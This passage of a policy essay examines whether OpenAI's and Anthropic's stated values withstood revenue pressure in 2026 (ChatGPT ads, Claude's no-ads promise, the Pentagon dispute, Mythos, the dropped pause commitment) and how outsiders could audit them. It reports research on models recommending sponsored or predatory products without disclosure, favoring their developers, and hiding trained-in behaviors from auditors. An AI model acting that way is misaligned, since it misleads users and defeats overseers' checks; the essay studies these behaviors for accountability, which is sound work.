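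Defenders of regulation add that leaving the matter to companies isn't neutral either. If a developer tunes its model to reduce cancellations, the model's behavior reflects a view of what is good for users that nobody chose on its merits. Users can switch products, but they can't easily tell what a model has been trained to do to them, and the people most attached to a chatbot are the least likely to leave it.

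I think the reply works for rules on deception, manipulation and children, which people can agree on even if they have very different ideas of a good life. It is weaker for the DSA, because someone has to define "mental well-being" and no definition is neutral. A law could avoid much of this difficulty by specifying a question and letting users answer it. For example, it might require a developer to ask a random sample of heavy users, a month later, whether they are glad of the time they spent, and to publish the results. A user who is happy to have a chatbot for company would count in the product's favor.

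### Washington's inquiries and deadlines

Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies' deceptive statements, including claims about well-being. If a developer says publicly that it doesn't optimize for time on the site, and its internal launch metrics show that it does, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. In effect, developers must keep to what they have published about everyday well-being as well as catastrophes. However, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

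In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. Someone assessing a revenue conflict would want to know roughly the same things. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to accuse anyone or publish the answers.

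The FTC's 2026 inquiry is more adversarial. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC has announced no finding against either company. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over the emails and board minutes that outsiders need for the fourth part of the test, but the public may see them only if the case goes to court.

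The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, not a law. According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before settling what the auditors should check.

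### Federal attempts to override state law

Most of the American rules described here are state laws, which the federal government may override. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a legislative proposal that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override would require an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

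Developers have drafted their own proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into a federal framework. The blueprint appeared in the same week as a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this approach "reverse federalism" and presents the state laws as a common baseline. OpenAI has also argued that powerful AI now requires more than voluntary commitments. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording.

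For users' well-being, which state laws Congress overrides matters more than how strong the new federal standard is. The state laws that OpenAI wants to build on concern catastrophic risk. If Congress adopted their content and also barred states from regulating AI models in other ways, SB 243 could be overridden without a replacement. An exception for child safety would keep the break reminders for minors, but it might not keep the suicide protocol for adults.

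## Business decisions in which revenue and stated values conflicted

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves settled most of the 2026 conflicts between revenue and their stated values. Five of their decisions have enough of a public record to assess. Two are about advertising and, like the GPT-4o rollback and the dispute over adult content, concern what is good for users. The other three concern military use or catastrophic risk.

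| Decision | Subject | Money at stake | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads in ChatGPT | Users' good | $1 billion a year by August 2026 | Took it | Failed on health topics; otherwise no safeguard used |
| No ads in Claude | Users' good | Perhaps $150 million a year so far | Gave it up | Unresolved |
| Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" | Military use | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other customers | Gave it up | Unresolved |
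| Limited release of Mythos | Safety | No published figure | Delayed it | Unresolved |
| End of Anthropic's commitment to pause | Safety | No published figure | Dropped the commitment | Safeguard removed before any known test |

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on American adults using ChatGPT's free version or its $8-a-month Go plan. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles for these ads. OpenAI said that ads would support its mission by making AI more accessible and would not influence answers. Advertisers would not see conversations. Users could turn off personalization and always pay for a version without ads. OpenAI also wrote, "We prioritize user trust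 and user experience over revenue," and promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

The argument that ads widen access is serious. Running a chatbot for people who pay nothing is expensive, and a student who gets more free help with algebra may be better off even with an ad for meal kits under the answer. The Model Spec applies to the chatbot's answers, not to ads placed below them, so introducing ads did not in itself contradict OpenAI's account of human goods.

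OpenAI hoped to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ad sales had reached a pace of $1 billion a year by August 31. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* still expected the company to miss its 2026 goal by a wide margin. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* noted that ads remained a small part of OpenAI's revenue while the company faced pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before a share offering. Most of the money at stake is therefore in future growth, which gives OpenAI a reason to loosen its rules over time.

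Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, signed the January announcement. There is no public record that the OpenAI Foundation or its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision, and the principles did not name an outside body that could enforce them.

The best-known objection came from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models. She resigned on February 9, the day the ads first appeared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarizes her New York Times essay. Hitzig argued that people tell ChatGPT about their medical fears and their marriages because they believe it has no hidden agenda, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they say. She did not object to ads as such, and she expected the first ones to follow the principles. But she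 thought later ones might not, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

She suggested using profits from some customers to pay for others' free access. Failing that, she wanted binding oversight, or an independent trust that would control users' data and have a legal duty to those users.

Readers can check her prediction against OpenAI's own pages. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) contains the launch rules, and *Ad policies* (2026), which OpenAI updated on November 20, contains the current ones. Two October announcements, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, cover the format and reach of the ads.

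| | February 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | No ads near health or mental health | No ads where someone discloses a sensitive health condition or serious mental distress |
| Politics | No ads near politics | No ads near political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning |
| Regulated products | No ads near regulated topics | Approved US advertisers may promote medical tests, credit cards, personal loans and more |
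| Choice of ad | Topic, past chats, past responses to ads | Also lists of chosen customers, with bids tied to results |
| Format | Below the answer | Also larger visual ads, including while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Reach | United States | 89 countries |

The change on health matters most to users. In February, a person asking what causes back pain should have seen no ad. Under the November wording, that person could see one for a hospital or a medical test, though a person describing their own cancer should still see none. OpenAI did not break its word, because it had said that the broad exclusion applied during the test and that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured. But the rule loosened in the direction Hitzig feared, and it now allowed ads from businesses with a lot to spend.

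OpenAI's current policy also includes protections that the launch announcement did not spell out. It bars ads from conversations that show loneliness, grief, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and it bans all ads for debt settlement. Someone who writes that they can't pay the rent should see no loan offer, though someone who asks in general terms how to combine credit card balances might. OpenAI relies mostly on automated systems to distinguish between such conversations, and the policy gives no error rate for them.

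These protections probably cost OpenAI little. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million people a week show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If each of them would otherwise see ten ads a week, excluding them would cost about $37 million a year, less than 4% of the August pace. This uses the launch price of about $60 per thousand views, reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Excluding every conversation about health would presumably cost much more, and OpenAI narrowed that exclusion.

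In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as a purchase. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model works out what a person wants over several messages and runs the auction among advertisers. OpenAI can keep its promise not to optimize for time spent and still earn more when a conversation ends in a sale. The promise guards against the best-known fault of social media, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer users toward purchases.

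OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong. It gave no figures in either update. A trust survey would also probably miss people who bought something they later regretted.

OpenAI says that personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It does not explain why, but strict European privacy law is a likelier reason than conviction, since the company sells personalized ads elsewhere. If so, a law meant to protect privacy made OpenAI forgo some revenue, even though under OpenAI's own account of goods, personalized ads are acceptable as long as users can switch them off.

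No safeguard kept OpenAI from introducing ads and taking the revenue. Nothing in the Spec forbade the launch, so the launch itself was not a safeguard failure. The health exclusion did fail. It limited ad revenue, and OpenAI narrowed it within ten months of announcing it. The exclusion was a weak safeguard from the start, because OpenAI had promised it for a test and could decide when the test ended.

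### Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. The company wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests." It gives the example of a person who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic added that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it an incentive to keep people's attention, when the most useful conversation might be short.

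The promise appears to stand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the October registration statement and no sign of plans for one. Anthropic could still change its approach, however, and has said only that it will be open about its reasons if it needs to do so. It also wants Claude to handle purchases that users ask for, and it does not rule out taking a commission on them. An assessor should watch for a commission because it would bring back much of the conflict in the sleep example.

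Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the promise costs, but forecasts quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* allow a rough one. They put Claude's 2026 audience at 5.4% of American internet users and ChatGPT's at 36.6%. If Claude earned as much from ads per user as ChatGPT did in August, it would make about $150 million a year, which is less than Anthropic took in every day in the third quarter.

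The announcement presents the decision as the company's own and credits neither the Trust nor the board. Anthropic also marketed the decision with Super Bowl commercials in which crude ads interrupted private conversations with an AI, under the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads like the ones depicted, and that ads let people who can't afford a subscription use better AI. Anthropic respects that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

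Anthropic's choice to keep its product ad-free does not settle whether its account of human goods is protected from commercial pressure. The company gave up some revenue, but no safeguard is known to have played a part. Executives' convictions explain the choice well, and so does the appeal of an ad-free product to the businesses that provide most of Anthropic's growth.

### The Pentagon's demand

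Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that once it had bought a product, it should be able to use it for any lawful purpose.

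Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

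The contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, so each year's share was at most about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The designation threatened far more revenue. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court in March that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published in Law360, advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

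Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco sided with the company at an early stage of one case. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in another, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was weighing its options.

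Of the five decisions, this one is the clearest case of a company accepting a large loss for a stated value. The threat was public, the deadline was short, and Anthropic refused before it could know how much it would lose. The decision satisfies the first and third parts of the four-part test.

The other two parts are not. Anthropic had written the prohibitions itself and could have waived them, as it had already waived other terms. No public evidence shows that the Trust or the board insisted on them. In February, the Trust's appointees did not yet hold a majority of board seats, so they could not have outvoted a chief executive who wanted to sign. Delaware law allowed the refusal but did not require it. Amodei's own conviction remains the simplest explanation for the refusal, and the verdict is unresolved.

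The dispute also complicates the case for legal mandates, because a government that can protect users from a company can also punish the company for keeping a restriction, especially when the government is a large customer.

### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws that attackers could exploit. It gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Anthropic lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the project's partners. The stated value was preventing serious harm, and most of the people it protected were not Claude users.

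Anthropic published no forecast of the sales it gave up. It priced Mythos at five times the rate of its leading public model and committed up to $100 million in free use to the project. Those figures suggest a real sacrifice, but demand at that price is unknown. Anthropic might also have lacked the computing capacity to serve such an expensive model to everyone.

Anthropic explained in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risk, had not required the restriction, so the most obvious safeguard was not the reason for it. The trustees' reported advice is not known to have changed the outcome. The launch also impressed potential customers with how powerful Anthropic's models had become.

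The sacrifice was also temporary, because by November Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos itself. Waiting until safeguards were ready was a sensible way to honor a safety commitment, but it is unresolved whether the decision shows that Anthropic's values are protected from commercial pressure.

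### The end of the commitment to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures had not kept up. It dropped that unconditional promise in the version published on February 24, 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a commitment to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

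Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones decide how fast AI advances. Anthropic also argued that it could not always tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

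These are serious arguments, and changing a promise openly is better than quietly ignoring it. But the commitment was supposed to hold under competition, because a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would lose customers to a rival.

Anthropic did not give revenue as a reason for dropping the pause, but its commercial and safety arguments have become hard to separate. An executive worried about market share would have made the same decision as one worried about reckless competitors. Mowshowitz reads the October registration statement as telling investors that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed, and that it will not slow down on its own.

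Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. No public record shows that the trustees objected. As far as outsiders know, the commitment never had to block a model that Anthropic wanted to train before the company removed it, so it did not fail in a particular revenue conflict. If internal records showed that a pause was close when Anthropic made the change, the commitment should be judged a failure.

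### How far the safety and military cases carry over

Anthropic published its new policy on the day Hegseth met with Amodei, and it refused the Pentagon two days later. Within a week, the same leaders gave up one costly restriction and kept another. No public evidence connects the two decisions. The simplest explanation is that the leaders kept the restriction they still believed in and dropped the one they no longer did. If so, a restriction protects users only as long as the leaders believe in it.

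The Pentagon dispute gives some reassurance about how Anthropic will treat users. Leaders who would risk billions of dollars over surveillance probably care how money affects their judgment, and they may also refuse to make Claude addictive.

But the two kinds of decision are very different. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic cross a line it had drawn in a contract, and he set a deadline. Dependence on a chatbot would more likely grow through dozens of small changes, each with good test results and each too minor to reach the chief executive, so there might never be a moment at which anyone had to refuse. The advertising cases are much closer to this, and in ChatGPT the rules loosened step by step.

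### When refusing money is good business

A skeptic could accept all of these facts and still argue that Anthropic sacrificed nothing, because it was investing in its reputation and gained business as a result. Its refusal to run ads gave it material for a popular commercial. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the days after the Pentagon dispute became public. According to Rijo, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the designation should have begun to hurt the company.

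The growth figures are only weak evidence that the decision involved no sacrifice. Revenue might have grown even faster without the designation, and much of the increase came from demand for AI in general. A decision can also be a sacrifice if the people who made it expected it to lose money, even if it later turns out to be profitable.

A forecast written before Anthropic decided to refuse ads would show whether the company expected to lose revenue, provided the forecast counted the likely gain in reputation as well as the lost sales. If finance staff expected the refusal to bring in more revenue from business customers than it lost, revenue and stated values did not conflict, even if the announcement was sincere. If they expected a net loss and the company went ahead, a skeptic who attributes the refusal to commercial motives is wrong about that case.

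Unpublicized refusals would be even better evidence, because a company doesn't improve its reputation by turning down a feature or a client in private. A developer could keep a dated record of these refusals, with the revenue forecast for each, and let an outsider read it a year later. If Anthropic had declined to supply a companion app, for example, a record of that decision would be better evidence of its priorities than its Super Bowl campaign is.

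What a company does once refusing revenue becomes expensive also matters. If OpenAI reached its goal of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, and Claude's audience stayed the same size relative to ChatGPT's, Anthropic's promise not to run ads in Claude would cost it about $15 billion a year, a figure that public shareholders could also calculate.

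## What outsiders would need in order to check

Several of the 2026 decisions remain unresolved because the companies hold the evidence that would settle them. Anyone can compare editions of a value specification and question a chatbot. But an outsider needs company documents to find out why a company released one version of a model and dropped another, and access to its systems to find out what it rewarded in training. An assessor should start with the public material, because a quick test can show which documents to ask for.

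### Testing a model against its published rules

Comparing editions shows what a developer promises. Researchers use adherence tests to measure how closely a model's behavior matches the published value specification. They split the document into separate statements, write prompts that might lead the model to violate each one, and collect the replies. A second model, the judge, then labels each reply as compliant or not.

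*SpecEval* used 20 prompts for each of 118 statements in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main test was deliberately lenient, because each developer's own model judged the replies. Anthropic's model still complied only 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The judges failed some replies by mistake. For example, OpenAI's document limited the model to generic safety advice in an emergency, so the judges failed replies that explained how to do CPR. Anyone running such a test should read a sample of the failed replies before blaming the developer.

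Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, made the test harder by writing four prompts for each rule: a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case, and an attempt to push the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o broke the rule on 36% of the prompts for rules worded as strict requirements in OpenAI's Model Spec. Two Claude models did so on 0% and 3% of the prompts for Anthropic's strict rules.

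Much of that gap reflects differences in the documents and in the models' ages. The same Claude models broke OpenAI's strict rules about 19% of the time, so OpenAI's rules seem harder to follow. The GPT-4o version was also 16 months older than the edition of the Spec used in the test. On a smaller set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's strict rules 32% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

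The measured violation rate also depends on which model judges the replies. When Rhodes and Singer had three models judge a sample of the same replies, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that one version breaks a rule more often than another, but should be much more cautious about the exact rate.

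Other researchers look for places where a specification conflicts with itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models and measured how much the answers differed.

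The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five broke the Spec in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles that contradict each other. In other cases, the models gave very different answers and the judges passed them all. Commercial pressure could change a model's behavior there without producing a violation, so an assessor should test those cases again after every release.

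Adherence tests have a serious gap in how they cover well-being. Rhodes and Singer included only rules that a model can keep or break in a single response or action. A model that gradually becomes a lonely person's only confidant may never send a message that breaks a rule. Testing for that would take simulated conversations lasting weeks, or surveys of real users.

Developers could do much of this work themselves. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organization GovAI, Chan proposes that developers describe how they make their models follow a specification and report how well the models do so.

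### How many replies a comparison needs

Suppose Alder releases a new version of its study companion. An assessor suspects that it discourages users from seeing their friends in 8% of replies to a certain kind of message, up from 5%. The assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of replies needed from each version is approximately:

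(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two rates would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the rates, so small changes take many replies to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 replies from each version.

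With 1,055 replies from each version, the assessor would expect about 53 harmful replies from the old one and 84 from the new one. With only 200 each, the assessor would expect 10 and 16, and would miss the rise more than three times out of four. A small test that finds "no significant change" is therefore weak evidence that harmful replies have not become more common.

The calculation assumes a perfect judge and independent replies. If the judge missed 20% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the assessor would need about 2,750 replies from each version. Asking the same 50 questions 21 times would give the assessor less information than asking 1,055 different ones. Outsiders should collect replies from the old version before the developer withdraws it.

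### Whether models favor sponsors or their own developers

Researchers have run similar tests on conflicts of interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and used the system prompt to suggest that they prioritize certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Because the prompt was only a suggestion, a model could still recommend the cheaper one.

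Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time on average, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The models recommended it to apparently wealthy customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but it failed to disclose a sponsorship in 98% of the cases that tested disclosure. GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, 71% of the time.

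*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of these experiments on twelve models. Adding a user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request does not help with harmful sponsored products. It also depends on users suspecting a bias, and few people do when they ask for help.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as they did with the search engine. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that these people were not significantly less willing to keep their book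 when offered a dollar instead. So the chatbot changed what people chose, but the experiments did not show that it left them worse off.

The result also depends on where the sponsorship appears. Columbia University describes research in which AI shopping agents became less likely to choose a product when the web page labeled it "Sponsored". In the flight experiment, the instruction came from the company running the assistant.

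None of these experiments tests OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, since OpenAI says it keeps ads and answers separate. An outsider could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts in a country with ads and one without, and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser. Differences between the two markets would complicate the comparison, so the assessor should also ask the questions in a single country before and after ads arrive there.

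Models may also favor the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. They registered their method in advance and scored favoritism from 0 (none) to 1 (total). xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no clear effect.

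The pattern varies with the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a post and estimate the chance of reaching AGI with language models by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post was tagged with Anthropic's name. GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was lower when the post was tagged with Google's name.

### Why behavior does not reveal motive

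Finke and Casper give three possible explanations for why a model defends its developer. The company may be protecting its reputation, and they note that Claude's constitution asks Claude to be careful about causing Anthropic reputational harm. The company might instead have trained the model on employees' writing, which tends to be kind about the employer, without intending any bias. Or the model might have developed the tendency by itself during training.

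*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) strengthens the case that a model's preference for its developer has an innocent cause. It found that models preferred a particular company after being told they were its product. If a model's preference changes with the company named in its prompt, its real developer's commercial plans cannot be the whole explanation.

The same difficulty applies to flattery and dependence. If Alder's new version discourages friendships more often, the cause might be a decision to reduce cancellations, a badly designed reward or an accident. The 1,055 replies would look the same in all three cases. They justify asking Alder to fix the model, but the four-part test also requires evidence of what the company knew and expected to earn.

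### What documents would add

The governing agreements show who could have stopped a decision. Anthropic's trust agreement is now public, and an assessor should check whether the later filings include the Trust's separate voting agreement. Side agreements can be very important. According to loops, an earlier charter required special approval for certain matters but listed those matters only in a private agreement.

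Knowing who makes ordinary release decisions also helps outsiders identify which records to check. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards against severe risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether they are sufficient. A law professor who read Anthropic's prospectus found no explicit requirement that the board decide on releases. The most useful records may therefore be an executive's emails and the launch team's notes.

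An assessor should ask for the launch metrics the company chose before a trial, the results on all of them, and the results for versions it rejected. If a company tracked both cancellations and loneliness but reported only one to its executives, that shows which it prioritized. Pay also shows a company's priorities. American rules make listed companies disclose how they pay their top executives, but not whether a product manager earns a bigger bonus when people chat longer.

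The most useful document would be a log of every time managers consulted a guardian, including the times they ignored the advice. Each entry would give the question, the revenue forecast, the guardian's answer and what the company did.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI for something similar in September 2026. It listed eight topics for the company's first annual report on its mission:

1. What counts as a "safety and security" decision, with the contract language that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right.
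2. When and how the committee used its authority, including whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the board document that defines its powers.
3. The committee's money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, in numbers.
4. How OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, and what the committee did.
5. How directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between them, with examples, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.
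6. Whether OpenAI still promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first, and how it would do so.
7. Whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a share offering.
8. Which directors OpenAI considers independent, and by what standard.

The first two items could settle how far the committee's remit extends and help outsiders assess its two formal delays. But the list omits revenue forecasts, launch metrics and pay, and without a forecast nobody can tell whether a delay conflicted with revenue. Anyone using the list to study commercial pressure would need to add all three.

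### What inside access would add

Outsiders would need training records as well as documents describing the company's decisions, because the records show what the company rewarded. An inspector would read the instructions given to human raters, examine the preference data, and check how much weight each reward signal carried. In the GPT-4o case, this would have shown how much influence users' thumbs-up ratings had gained. The inspector could also ask the company to retrain a small model without the suspect signal. If the flattery disappeared, the signal probably caused it, though the company might not have intended it.

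The inspector may suspect that a developer trained a model to pursue a goal and hid it. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well auditors could find such a goal. It gave an AI agent different tools to investigate 56 models that had been trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. The most effective tools questioned the model only from outside, using other models to generate a wide variety of questions. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped.

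This suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal through patient questioning. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and extra training against detection made the behavior harder to find. The researchers also knew that every model had a hidden behavior. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know that, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no hidden behavior or the audit missed it.

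A developer could also try to prove what it trained a model on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether a particular record was in its training data, so the developer needs to commit to the data beforehand. It does this by publishing a coded fingerprint of the data, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data.

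*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the data and the model at each step of training and links the records so that altering one breaks the chain. The system then replays randomly chosen steps to check whether they produce the recorded result. If it replayed 1% of steps, a trainer who added 300 undeclared steps would have about a 5% chance that none of them would be replayed. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

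Other methods rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a developer commits to its data and model, and auditors later query both. Proving every step of training is still too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving only how a finished model scores on passages the auditor picks. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

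Leading models are far larger, so none of this is ready for ChatGPT or Claude. Liu and Sharma's checker also needs at least the finished model, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Even a perfect proof that Alder never trained on its cancellation records would rule out only one route for commercial pressure, and Alder could not prove that the people who wrote its rating instructions were indifferent to revenue.

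### Audits in four grades

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for leading developers, so that readers know how much trust a clean result deserves. Several of its authors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

| Level | Access | Could find | Could miss | Rough cost |
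|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months with several model versions and limited internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Selective reporting of favorable tests; ignored release rules | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
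| 3 | Years, with full access to models, training data and relevant messages | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. A level 2 audit would be enough to check most well-being claims, since it can reveal whether a company reported only its flattering results. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of a level 2 audit, though METR was studying the pace of research. An assessor who suspects that executives are hiding a commercial motive would need a level 3 audit. Brundage and colleagues expected that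 level to be possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and only with large investments.

Companies of this size can easily afford audits, but keeping the auditors independent is harder, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed. The paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 up, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

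### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Developers object that competitors could learn valuable training methods from a published audit, which is a fair reason to limit what the public sees but not what an auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. On questions about well-being, secrecy and auditing often conflict less than developers suggest, since a rival would gain little from learning, for example, that Alder's survey found users confiding less in their friends.

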